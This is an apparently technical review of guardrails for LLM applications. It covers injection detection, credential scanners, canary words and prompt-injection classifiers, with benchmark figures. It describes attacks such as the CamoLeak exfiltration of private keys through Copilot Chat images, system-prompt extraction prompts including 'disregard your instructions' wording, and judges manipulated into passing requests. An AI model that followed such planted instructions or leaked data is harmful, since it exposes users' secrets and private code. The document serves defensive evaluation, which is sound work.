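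In its tutorial, NVIDIA asks a model for a Python script that fetches weather data with two common networking libraries. The check replaces the answer with a refusal that names the `code` rule. NVIDIA presents this as proof that the check works, but the refusal is a false positive if the answer goes to a programmer who only reads it. The default rules cover Python code that uses networking or runs system commands, which coding assistants write routinely. NVIDIA acknowledges that these rules can match quoted code and advises developers to write custom rules if their application needs to allow it.

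*Agentic security* includes almost the same request for a weather script, but in its example the model's full answer comes through. The configuration lists the four classes but omits the output flow that would run the check. A developer who copied it would have no injection detection, and would find this out only by testing it with text that should trigger a rule.

Red Hat's credential-word pattern would block that script if a developer applied the pattern to output, because the script stores the weather service's key in a variable called `api_key`. The tighter rule would allow the script, because the only value the script gives for the key is the 12-character placeholder `YOUR_API_KEY`.

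A coding assistant could apply the `code` rules only to code that the application is about to run and leave the programmer's copy alone. This removes many false alarms, but the rules are weak protection against malicious code that the application will run. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems before release, warned in October 2025 that attackers can disguise malicious code well enough to get past guardrails. The team recommends that the application work out which action the model's response calls for and then call one of a fixed set of permitted functions. If the application must run model-written code, it should do so in an isolated environment, called a sandbox.

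### Rejecting a response or removing part of it

The developer must choose an action for injection detection. The `reject` action withholds the response and returns a refusal listing the names of the rules that fired. These names help a developer find the cause of a false alarm, but an attacker can also use them to learn which rules to avoid, so a refusal without them might be better for a public application.

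`omit` removes the matched text and runs all the rules again on what is left. It delivers the shortened response only if nothing matches the second time, and it blocks the response if it cannot locate a match exactly. The second check is necessary because removing text joins the pieces on either side, which may together form something dangerous.

NVIDIA considers `reject` the safest choice and the most suitable for production. This seems right for code, since deleting one line can change what the rest of the program does. `omit` is easier to justify for a prose reply with a single script tag, where the customer loses nothing of value. NVIDIA's code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.injection_detection.actions*, also lists a function that would make the offending text harmless and leave it in place, but NVIDIA has not implemented it.

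Injection detection does not work with streamed output in the LLMRails engine, so a shop that used it there would have to make customers wait for the complete reply.

### Images and links that send data out

A response can leak data when a browser displays it. To show an image, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. If planted instructions make the model add private data to that address, whoever runs the server receives the data with the request. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

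The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described this problem in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's AI Red Team still finds it in new applications. The team recommends loading images only from a list of approved sites. For links, the application can show the full address before opening it, or require the user to copy and paste it. An output check can also strip addresses and formatting from the model's output. As a last resort, the team suggests turning off active content in the interface.

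GitHub went from the first of these remedies to something close to the last. The VS Code version of its assistant, Copilot Chat, had an image leak. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GitHub fixed it by blocking images from untrusted domains. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found another leak, in the Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. *CamoLeak*, his account of the flaw for the company, rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10.

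Mayraz planted hidden instructions in a proposed code change, and Copilot Chat followed them when another user asked about the change. The assistant had that user's permissions, so it could read their private code. GitHub already restricted images on its website to its own domains, but Mayraz found a way to get data out through its image service. In demonstrations, the attack obtained cloud access keys and the description of an unpatched security flaw from private projects.

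GitHub fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025. Legit Security reports that GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes a narrower fix, a ban on using the image service to leak data. Some accounts wrongly give CamoLeak the number CVE-2025-59145 in the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE's official record for that number, *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), concerns a compromised JavaScript package.

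Neither keyword rule above would have caught this leak, because the response did not contain the keys as readable text. A check that allowed images from GitHub's domains would also have missed it. Disabling images prevents leaks through image links however the model encodes the data, but users can no longer see diagrams in the chat. If the shop wants its assistant to show product photos, it could allow images only from its own server, provided that the server does not fetch pictures from other sites on request.

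## SecretSifter and its rivals: how well credential scanners work

Both keyword patterns in the previous section missed the leak in "Use k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8 to connect" because the key has no label. Dedicated credential scanners have a better chance of catching it because they also check a string's format and randomness. But most of them search program code, and most published tests use code too.

### How scanners recognise a key

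Many providers give their keys a fixed prefix and length. The payment company Stripe starts its secret keys with `sk_live_` or `sk_test_`, so a pattern that looks for those prefixes needs no label and almost never matches ordinary prose. Hemanth Gorijala, an independent security researcher, develops SecretSifter, an open-source scanner that looks for credentials in web traffic. Gorijala (2026) reports that it has 134 prefix-based rules, for providers such as GitHub, Slack and Anthropic.

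Some keys have no distinctive prefix. A subscription key for Azure API Management, a Microsoft gateway that controls access to a company's services, is 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). SecretSifter has another 52 rules for keys like this, which fire only if a word associated with the vendor appears nearby. For other keys it relies on general labels such as `clientSecret`, much as the keyword patterns do. Labels are less useful in code that websites send to browsers, because build tools shorten names to save space (`subscriptionKey` may become `b`). Models usually write code with readable names, so labels should work better on their responses.

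Shannon entropy measures how varied a string's characters are and how evenly it uses them. If pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the different characters. In "password", s appears twice and the other six letters once each. Each of those six has a share of 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits. The s has a share of 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the total is 2.75. The key k7Qm2vX9tLp4RzW8 has 16 different characters, each contributing 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits, for a total of 4. SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5 bits, which separates the two.

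A string of n characters can't exceed log₂ n bits of entropy, so nothing shorter than 12 characters can reach 3.5 bits. The password "Sunny-Day7" scores only 2.9. A string of digits can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the check won't flag the shop's tracking numbers if they contain only digits. The order of the characters doesn't affect the score, so `abcdefghijklmnop` scores 4 bits, the same as the key.

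File hashes are harder to distinguish from credentials. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it looks random by design. MD5 hashes, which are common, and Azure subscription keys both have 32 hexadecimal digits. So does a UUID, a widely used type of identifier, without its hyphens. Random strings of this length have an average entropy of about 3.6 bits, so a threshold of 3.5 flags most hashes and still misses some keys. No other threshold would separate them, because hashes and keys are statistically alike. A scanner needs the surrounding text or a record of which keys exist, so SecretSifter's general rule requires both high entropy and a credential label.

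Scanners also keep lists of strings to ignore. SecretSifter's lists cover more than 90 names that never belong to a credential, 30 domains that host shared web files, and common placeholders. These lists remove false alarms with little effort, but they can also hide real keys. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) describes developers who put live keys on an ignore list because the website needs them in the browser.

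A scanner can also query the issuer to check whether a key works. Gorijala advises against this in security assessments because each query leaves a log entry with the issuer and may set off an alert. Neither matters much to a shop testing its own key, but the customer would have to wait for the result. The shop can detect its own keys without a query by storing a hash of each one and comparing it with the hash of every substring of the same length in the reply.

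The last method uses patterns to collect candidate strings and a language model to assess each one from the surrounding text. SecretSifter offers this as an option, off by default. If the model runs on another company's servers, the scanner shortens candidates of more than 40 characters before sending them, but it sends shorter ones whole, including many keys. Gorijala recommends a local model for sensitive work.

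### The SecretSifter benchmark

In September 2026, Gorijala published a comparison of SecretSifter with eight other scanners. It used material from an authorised security assessment of about 2,000 web applications at one organisation. Of these applications, 113 were sending live credentials to visitors' browsers.

To list the real credentials in the applications, Gorijala had Claude Opus 4.7 read their JavaScript and extract every value it considered a serious secret, without seeing any scanner's rules or results. GPT-5.5 then judged the 247 candidates and agreed with 207 of them. It could catch wrong entries but not omissions, since it saw only Claude's candidates. After human review, deduplication and a manual search for credentials Claude had missed, the list contained 194 credentials, of which Claude had found 166.

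Gorijala then ran the nine scanners on the same code. Four of the rivals accept custom rules and, according to the paper, received six extra rules for the most common credential formats in the collection. When a scanner reported a string that was not on the list, a reviewer checked it against the same definition of a secret and counted it as a false positive if it did not qualify.

| Scanner | Credentials found (of 194) | False positives | Precision | Recall |
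|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 24 | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 8 | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 1,402 | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| JSluice | 62 | 89 | 41.1% | 32.0% |
| Titus | 40 | 11 | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| JSMiner | 12 | 6 | 66.7% | 6.2% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 0 | 100% | 3.6% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 7 | 8 | 46.7% | 3.6% |
| Cariddi | 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |

SecretFinder relies on patterns alone and raised about 22 false alarms for every real credential. Its broad patterns matched file hashes, build fingerprints and the names of page elements. TruffleHog had slightly higher precision than SecretSifter but found fewer than half as many credentials. JSluice and Titus analyse the structure of the code, which kept their false alarms far below SecretFinder's. Gorijala thinks they missed credentials because shortened names had removed the context both tools rely on.

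The other eight scanners found nothing that SecretSifter missed, so running them alongside it on this code would only have added false alarms. None of the nine found the 43 credentials that SecretSifter missed. Gorijala gives this number as 27, but that leaves out 16 that Claude found and the scanners did not.

Gorijala developed SecretSifter and also designed the test that it won. Gorijala discloses this and points out that SecretSifter's rules were public before the benchmark existed. But the second paper acknowledges that Gorijala wrote some of those rules knowing which types of credential the organisation used. They include the rules for Azure subscription keys and for encrypted settings stored next to their decryption key, two types that together make up 91 of the 194 credentials. SecretSifter would therefore probably find a smaller share of the credentials elsewhere.

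The precision figure also depends on what counts as an error. SecretSifter picked out 249 Azure identifiers and addresses that the paper describes as public by design, and these can't be among its 24 false positives. A penetration tester wants to see them because an attacker needs them to use a stolen secret. In an output check they would be false alarms, and counting them that way would lower the precision from 86% to about 36%.

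The results by type of credential don't match the total either, since they imply that SecretSifter missed 5 credentials rather than 43. Gorijala attributes the mismatch to some credentials counting under several types, but the sizes of the types add up to exactly 194, so no credential can have been counted twice.

### What the follow-up changed

The second paper, from November 2026, uses a revised list of 198 values from 56 applications. SecretSifter found 158 of them, a recall of 79.8%, with a precision of 86.8%. But 40 of the 198 are identifiers and addresses that are not secret by themselves. The September paper left such values out because counting them would inflate the scores. Gorijala did not recompute the comparison without them, so the two-point rise in recall is not evidence that the scanner improved.

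All eight rivals have exactly the same numbers of hits and false positives as in September, even though the list changed. The papers also disagree about the settings. According to the second, the rivals ran with their default rules, without the six extra ones, but the September paper makes this unlikely. It reports that TruffleHog found 7% of a subset of 129 credentials with its default rules and about 50% with the six extra ones, so TruffleHog's 71 hits in the main comparison probably depended on the extra rules. It remains unclear why the four scanners that received the extra rule for 32 hexadecimal digits found none of the 54 Azure subscription keys.

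The second paper also mentions a separate analysis in which the four rivals that accept custom rules had all six. Gorijala reports that the best of them were statistically indistinguishable from SecretSifter on unencrypted credentials. SecretSifter kept its advantage on encrypted settings, but a customer-service reply is unlikely to contain any. The shop may therefore gain more from writing a rule for each kind of key it uses than from its choice of scanner.

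### A fine-tuned model and its balanced test

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, April 2025) tested the second-reader method on SecretBench, a public collection of 97,479 strings that 761 patterns had picked out of 818 code repositories. People had checked each string in context and found that 15,084 were real secrets, so the patterns alone had a precision of about 15%.

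The researchers gave the models each string with 200 characters of surrounding code. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did little better than chance without fine-tuning or examples. After fine-tuning on 24,000 labelled strings, it missed 37 of 1,500 secrets in a test and raised 4 false alarms on 1,500 harmless strings, for a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 99.7%. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 0.985. GPT-4o, given a few examples but no fine-tuning, had a precision of 93% and a recall of 95%.

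Half of the test strings were secrets, so precision was higher than it would be where secrets are rarer. With SecretBench's original proportions, the same error rates would give a precision of about 98.5%, which is still excellent. But suppose the patterns pick 10,000 strings out of the shop's replies and only 10 are real keys. The model would find nearly all 10 and raise about 27 false alarms, so its precision would be about 27%. The test also produced only four false alarms, too few for a firm estimate of the false positive rate. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.07% or as high as 0.7%, which would put precision on the shop's replies at about 57% or 13%, respectively.

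The model classifies only strings that a pattern has already found, so its 97.5% recall excludes any secrets the patterns miss. If the patterns found 80% of the shop's leaked keys, the combined recall would be about 78%. The training and test strings came from the same 818 repositories, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar code.

Some of the 37 misses came from different definitions of a secret. SecretBench labels a Stripe key beginning with `pk_test_` as sensitive, but the model classified it as harmless because Stripe intends such keys to be visible in a customer's browser. An organization would need to decide what counts as a secret before training or testing a classifier. The model also sometimes classified the same string differently depending on its context, which a fixed pattern for the string would not do.

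The fine-tuned model took about 0.2 seconds per string on one high-end graphics card. A reply usually contains few candidate strings, so the customer would hardly notice the delay.

### Keys in real conversations

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched for secrets in WildCode, a collection of 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that contain code. Patterns for labels such as `CLIENT_SECRET` matched 1,380 conversations, but many of the matches were placeholders that ChatGPT wrote for the user to fill in.

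To remove these, the researchers trained a small classifier on 100,000 artificial strings, half imitating real keys and half placeholders. It used 43 features of each string, the most useful being the number of digits and the entropy. The classifier was right on 99.7% of artificial test strings. Of the real conversations, 209 remained after filtering, and manual inspection found real keys in only 111 (53%).

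The training data probably explains part of the drop. The imitation keys included UUIDs and hash function outputs, so the classifier learned to keep strings that often aren't credentials. Its recall is unknown because the researchers don't report how many real keys were in the 1,171 conversations it removed.

In 84 of the 111 conversations, the user had supplied the key. A reply that repeats it reveals nothing new to that user, but it puts another copy in the logs. The shop's ruleset, which redacts customers' keys before the model call, would prevent many such cases. For the rest, the output check could compare a flagged key with the current customer's messages before reporting a leak. It would still report a key from another customer's conversation.

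### What is different about model responses

SecretSifter's benchmark and SecretBench both consist of code that companies and programmers had put into use. WildCode includes ChatGPT's replies, but the researchers counted whole conversations, so their figures don't show how well a scanner works on responses alone. Responses lack some of the noise in website code, such as build fingerprints, but they present other problems.

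Placeholders are probably the most common false positive. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that every model tested often wrote placeholder credentials such as "your_username" into its code. The security analysis classed them as hard-coded credentials, although good code samples should contain placeholders. Entropy checks help rule out simple placeholders, since `YOUR_API_KEY` scores only about 3.3 bits per character, but not realistic sample keys with a provider's prefix and random-looking characters.

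A classifier that reads the context might do better. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released as a preview, marks personal data and secrets in text and is small enough to run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.5% recall and 74.7% precision on secrets in CredData, a public collection of code. These figures are calculated per token, so a long key affects them more than a short password. OpenAI trained the model to leave placeholders alone, but it may still redact them, along with hashes and sample keys, according to the model card.

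Models also invent keys. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) tested a detector that checked only the format of codes in actual model output. They trained open models to know random 16-character codes, trained many of them further to refuse to disclose the codes, and then asked for the codes in various ways. The detector flagged 11,400 of 26,854 responses, of which 6,426 contained the right code and 4,974 a wrong one, a precision of 56%. Precision ranged from 45% to 82% across the models. Recall was 100%, but only because the researchers used the same processing to decide which responses were real leaks.

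Most of the wrong codes were presumably invented, although a copy with one mistaken character would also count as wrong. The shop's precision could be much lower or higher, since its customers rarely ask for secret codes. Blocking an invented key does little harm, but an alert about one might lead staff to revoke a working key and interrupt the shop's deliveries. Comparing the string with the stored hashes would show whether it is one of the shop's own keys.

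That comparison fails if even one character differs, so it also misses a key that the model has reformatted. *PrivDrift* (2026), a study of whether models reveal users' secrets in long conversations, first standardizes the secret and the response, then looks for a match. For a secret number, this means removing everything except digits, and for other secrets it means evening out capitals and spacing. If there is no match, a language model judges whether the response reveals the secret or a substantial part of it. The paper reports the two steps separately because the model can make mistakes.

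Removing the characters between digits can create false matches for short secrets. A reply with an order number, a date and a phone number might contain 40 digits, which form 37 overlapping four-digit sequences. The chance that one of them matches a random four-digit PIN is about 0.4%. For a 16-character key, the chance of an accidental match is small enough for the shop to ignore.

Scanners that don't know the secret have more trouble with unusual formatting. When de Bourcy and colleagues rewrote personal data and secrets in unusual forms, Privacy Filter's recall ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the form. They also say it is likely to miss keys split up by the surrounding code. In short artificial examples, the model found 71% of secrets with a label directly before them, 42% of those with a label after them and 36% of those with no label. The bare key at the start of this section would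 therefore be difficult for this model too.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), a small workshop study, also ran text checks on generated responses. Searching for matching text gave an F1 score of 0.51 and a false positive rate of 8%, which would mean about 800 false alarms in 10,000 harmless replies. A detector that read the model's internal activity before the model began to write did much better. A later section examines checks that use such signals during writing.

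## LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff: canary words and injection scanners under test

The scanners in the previous section look for keys, so they would miss a response in which the shop's assistant recited its refund rules. A canary word, the random string planted in the system prompt, might reveal that leak. A developer can also try to catch a request for the instructions before the model answers it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested both approaches in three open-source tools: LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff.

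### The prompts and the scanners

Gakh and Bahsi built a GPT-3.5 application that answers questions about stored documents. They wrote prompts that ask for its system prompt and kept only those that reliably obtained it. The final set has 11 classes of 1,000 prompts each. One class simply asks for the system prompt, and the others add known techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions or disguising the spelling. Another 1,000 prompts are ordinary requests to the application.

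The three tools contain six types of scanner:

- A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from examples to tell attacks from harmless text. It returns a probability. LLM Guard and Vigil use the same one, from Protect AI, the company behind LLM Guard and Rebuff.
- Known-phrase rules look for wording that is typical of attacks. Vigil uses YARA rules for this, and Rebuff compares the request with a list of phrases.
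- A similarity scanner converts the request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close it is to the vectors of stored attacks.
- A judge is a general-purpose model that scores how suspicious the request is.
- Prompt-response similarity compares the vector of the request with that of the response, on the theory that a manipulated model gives an answer unrelated to the request.
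- A canary check searches the response for the canary word.

| Scanner | Reads | Tool | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trained classifier | Request | LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Trained classifier | Request | Vigil | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Known phrases | Request | Vigil | 24.8% | 0% |
| Known phrases | Request | Rebuff | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity to stored attacks | Request | Vigil | 85.9% | 1.0% |
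| Similarity to stored attacks | Request | Rebuff | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Judge (GPT-4o) | Request | Rebuff | 86.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt-response similarity | Both | Vigil | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Canary word, default design | Response | Vigil | 0% | 0% |
| Canary word, default design | Response | Rebuff | 0–1% | Not given |

Only the last three rows involve the response, and none of those scanners worked as supplied. Prompt-response similarity probably failed because the request asked for the system prompt, so a response that leaks it is related to the request.

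The two classifier rows differ mainly in their score thresholds, which are 0.92 for LLM Guard and 0.98 for Vigil. Raising Vigil's threshold to 0.999 cut the false positive rate to 1.4% and left recall at 96.8%.

The phrase rules caught little except requests telling the model to disregard its instructions, and they missed some of those because the attacker used a synonym not on the list. The similarity scanners work best on attacks like those in their store. Rebuff's recall on requests with disguised spelling rose from 72% to nearly 100% after the researchers added examples with the same disguise.

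The judge's results depend heavily on the model and its instructions. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Rebuff flagged about half of the harmless requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that, across four wordings of a Llama judge's instructions, recall on planted instructions ranged from 11% to 93% and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. Gakh and Bahsi found that a request could manipulate Rebuff's judge into passing it, even with GPT-4o. The same concern applies to judges that read output, such as the one in GitHub Agentic Workflows (covered in a later section).

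### Why the canary word did not appear

Rebuff puts its canary word at the start of the system prompt, according to the documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Vigil does the same. Its default canary word has 16 characters inside punctuation that resembles an HTML comment, according to Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*. Rebuff's word has 8 characters inside similar punctuation.

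In the study, GPT-3.5 repeated the system prompt but left out the canary word. Vigil's check detected none of the leaks, and Rebuff's detected 0% or 1%, depending on the class. Gakh and Bahsi then moved the word to the middle of the system prompt, between two sentences. Vigil's check still detected none, and Rebuff's detected only a few.

Finally, they added a line to the end of the system prompt in Rebuff's version. The line told the model that it had a secret, gave the canary word, and said to include the word only when someone asked for the system instructions. Detection rose to an average of 72%. The rate varied by class, from 41% for plain requests and 42% for requests with disguised spelling up to 94%. These are shares of attack prompts, and GPT-3.5's answers vary between runs, so some misses may be runs in which nothing leaked.

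Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat the canary word as part of its instructions. An attacker typically asks for the "initial prompt" or "system instructions", and the model may not treat a random string placed before the instructions as part of either. The added line makes the word part of an instruction, so the model repeats it with the others. They also think the model treated the punctuation around Vigil's word as comment marks and therefore ignored the word.

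The evidence for the comment theory is weaker. Rebuff uses the real HTML comment marks and Vigil only a variation on them, but Vigil's word was the one that never appeared. *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024), an earlier master's thesis on the same tools, found that removing the marks did not improve detection. Moving Rebuff's word to the middle of the system prompt raised detection to between 21% and 84% in the thesis but hardly helped in the later study. Both studies used GPT-3.5 and a similar application, so it is unclear how much the position matters.

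A demonstration can hide the problem if the attacker is after the hidden token itself, because any successful attack then sets off the check. This is true of the example attack in LangChain's documentation and of the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues. Someone who wants the shop's refund rules has no reason to ask for a token, so the shop should test its canary word with requests for the instructions, on the model it uses. It could also compare each response directly with the system prompt, as PromptKeeper does (see the next section).

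The added line may also cause false alarms. Rebuff's other three scanners flagged 0, 7 and 21 of the 1,000 harmless requests, at most 28 between them, but the complete tool flagged 34. If these figures are consistent, the canary word appeared in at least 6 harmless responses. The shop's ruleset blocks replies containing the canary word from the first day. At a rate of 0.6%, it would block about 600 good replies in 100,000, so a canary word with such a line also needs a trial in logging mode.

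### Other uses of canaries

Vigil has another canary mode, which neither study tested. The system prompt tells the model to put the canary word in every response. If a response lacks it, the user's text may have overridden the developer's instructions. This check could detect an injection that leaks nothing, but it would raise a false alarm if the model simply left out the word. The application would also have to remove the word before delivering each reply.

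Chauhan and Revankar planted fake credentials instead of a random word. A fake key looks like the real ones next to it, so an attacker who extracts a key may get a fake and set off the check. Suppose the model's input contains m real credentials and k fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random. If β is the share of leaked fakes that the check misses, the chance of detection is

P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

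With one real key, three fakes and a β of 1%, the chance of detection is 0.75 × 0.99, or about 74%. It can fall to zero if something in the input reveals which key works. If the developer follows OWASP's advice and keeps real keys out of the input, m is zero and the chance is 99%, but the fakes then serve only as an alarm because there is no real key to protect.

The check for planted credentials caught 30% of attacks in a test on public attack prompts. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts and added 2 milliseconds to each response.

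### How the rule for combining scanners changes the totals

A tool with several scanners must combine their results into one decision. Rebuff raises an alarm if any scanner fires, so its recall is at least as high as its best scanner's, but its false positive rate is also at least as high as its worst scanner's. If a tool instead raises an alarm only when both of its two scanners fire, its recall and false positive rate are each no higher than the lower of the two scanners' rates.

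Vigil's rule, as Gakh and Bahsi applied it, raises an alarm if either the phrase rules or the canary check fires, or if the classifier and the similarity scanner both fire. The researchers also propose their own combination of scanners from Vigil and Rebuff. It raises an alarm if the phrase rules, the similarity scanner or the repaired canary check fires, or if the classifier and the judge both fire.

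| Tool | What raises an alarm | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard | Its one classifier | 12.7% | 99.9% |
| Rebuff | Any scanner | 3.4% | 98.1% |
| Vigil | Classifier and similarity together, or either other scanner | 0% | 83.8% |
| Researchers' combination | Phrases, similarity or canary, or classifier and judge together | 1.6% | 98.1% |

Vigil's classifier flagged 50 harmless requests and its similarity scanner flagged about 10, but they never flagged the same one, so Vigil raised no false alarms. Requiring both to flag a request also lowered recall. The similarity scanner missed about one attack in seven, and although the classifier flagged nearly all of these, it could not raise an alarm by itself. Elsewhere, the paper describes Vigil's default as requiring the phrase rules, the classifier and the similarity scanner to fire together. Under that rule, recall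 could not exceed 24.8%, the recall of the phrase rules alone.

The figures for Rebuff are for an improved version that has the repaired canary word, a fix for errors in the judge, and GPT-4o as the judge, with a threshold fitted to the test prompts. According to Rebuff's page, the default judge is GPT-3.5. With that judge, Rebuff would flag about half of all harmless requests, because an alarm from any one scanner is enough to flag a request.

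The researchers' combination has the same recall as Rebuff and less than half as many false alarms, probably because the judge can no longer flag a prompt by itself. It runs two language models on each request, and the researchers designed it after seeing the results on the same prompts. Vigil's classifier alone did almost as well at the 0.999 threshold, so the extra scanners may not be worth running.

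Adding a scanner that rarely raises false alarms is a better trade-off. Chauhan and Revankar's input filter had a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 15%. When they added the check for planted credentials and counted an alarm from either one, recall rose to 82% and the false positive rate stayed at 15%. They point out that combining checks this way can never lower the false positive rate.

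A tool can also add up points instead of counting alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) assigns 3.6 points to an attempt to override instructions and 3.1 to an imitation of a system message, and adds 2.4 if both occur. A total of 9 or more raises an alert, as do certain combinations. If a customer quotes a suspicious email that says to disregard earlier instructions, that sentence alone could set off one of Vigil's phrase rules. Under the points scheme, it would score 3.6, which is too low to raise an alert by itself.

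### What the rates mean for 100,000 requests

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks, and the rates from the study hold.

| Tool | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard | 100 | About 12,700 | 0.8% |
| Rebuff | 98 | About 3,400 | 2.8% |
| Researchers' combination | 98 | About 1,600 | 5.8% |
| Vigil | 84 | 0 to about 300 | At least 22% |

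Vigil's range comes from testing it on only 1,000 harmless prompts. It raised no false alarms, but by the 3/n rule from the section on OpenAI Guardrails, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or about 300 in 99,900 harmless requests.

In the study, LLM Guard's precision was 98.9% because attacks outnumbered harmless prompts 11 to 1. Gakh and Bahsi recognised that the imbalance could mislead and ranked the tools by an F score weighted heavily towards precision. But false alarms barely lower precision when so few prompts are harmless, so LLM Guard scored 0.989, close to Vigil's 0.998.

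If the shop used LLM Guard to block requests, about one customer in eight would get no answer. Vigil would let 16 attacks through, though these would not necessarily cause leaks. When the researchers tried their 11,000 prompts on newer models, about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the attacks that an input scanner correctly flagged on those models would have failed anyway. A working canary check would mostly fire when the model had disclosed something.

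### Limits of the study

The results come from one application with one system prompt, and the target model was already old in 2025. The researchers kept only attacks that worked on that model, so recall could be quite different on attacks that succeed against current models. They also chose several thresholds using the same prompts they tested the scanners on, which probably makes those scanners look somewhat better than they are. The 1,000 prompts in a class are variations on a few handwritten ones, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent attacks would.

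Scanners also change over time. In Gakh's thesis, the first version of Protect AI's classifier caught about 70% of attacks, and the second caught 99.8%. False alarms rose from 1 to 4 on 50 harmless prompts, but that sample is too small to measure the increase reliably. Vigil and Rebuff have probably stopped improving. Gakh and Bahsi report that Vigil's last release was in 2023 and that Rebuff had received no updates since January 2024. They told the developers of both tools about the canary problem and got no reply.

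### Newer tests of the same classifier

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM Guard on four sets of attacks that try to extract system prompts. LLM Guard caught 92% to 96% of the attacks in two sets, but only 77% to 78% in a third, generated by an optimisation program, and 71% to 72% in a fourth, generated by an AI agent trained to find leaks. Its 99.9% recall in the earlier study therefore seems to depend on that study's use of handwritten attacks.

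The scanner's false positive rate ranged from 0.7% to 7.0%. On a single collection of harmless film reviews, it ranged from 0.7% to 5.5%, depending on which attacks the researchers had mixed in. The attacks should not affect how the scanner treats harmless text, so the variation probably comes from differences in the sampled text, and a single figure from this test deserves little weight.

Nayan and colleagues also built a detector, AdvGuard, that analyzes a series of requests instead of each one alone. It links requests with similar meanings and checks whether the pattern resembles someone rewording the same question to extract more of the system prompt. It caught 91% to 100% of the attacks. Its false positive rate was at most 3.4%, including on ordinary conversations with several turns, where a customer who keeps rephrasing a question about a missing parcel might produce a similar pattern.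 AdvGuard is not designed to detect an attacker who spreads the requests over several accounts.

Protect AI's classifier performs worse on text that no user wrote. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors on the results that an agent's tools return. Some results came from AgentDojo, the benchmark in OpenAI's test, and others from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. To ensure the results were harmless, Liu ran the benchmarks' correct tool calls without a model or any attack.

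At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 3.8% of ordinary text such as emails and web pages, but 30% of the harmless results from AgentDojo and 67% of those from τ-bench. An application that stopped whenever the classifier flagged something would fail on 80% of the τ-bench tasks even with no attacker. With the threshold raised to give a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught only 0.5% of the injections in AgentDojo and 10% of those in τ-bench.

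| Detector | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged, τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Protect AI's classifier, version 2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The first two columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last two use the threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1%. Horizon-Labs, a detector from 2026, was trained on text that resembles an agent's input. It caught 38% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older benchmark that places them in emails, tables and code. PIGuard, whose training data included over a thousand BIPIA examples, caught 95% on BIPIA and 2% on AgentDojo. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. How often a detector raised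 false alarms on one agent benchmark predicted fairly well how often it would on the other, but the share of attacks it caught on one did not predict the share it caught on the other.

Harmless instructions are a common source of false alarms. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that Protect AI's classifier caught 89% of attacks in retrieved documents and flagged 7% of harmless ones. Meta's older Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% but flagged 69% of harmless documents. The paper attributes the false alarms to how-to text, which consists of instructions. The shop's help pages contain many sentences like "Print the label and attach it to the parcel", so such a detector could hide many of the pages from the assistant.

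Text about security causes similar problems. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of difficult harmless examples. Roughly a third of the wrongly flagged texts had scores above 0.9, and no threshold held these errors to 10% while keeping good overall detection. General safety classifiers flagged fewer of the harmless examples (15% and 18%) but missed far more attacks.

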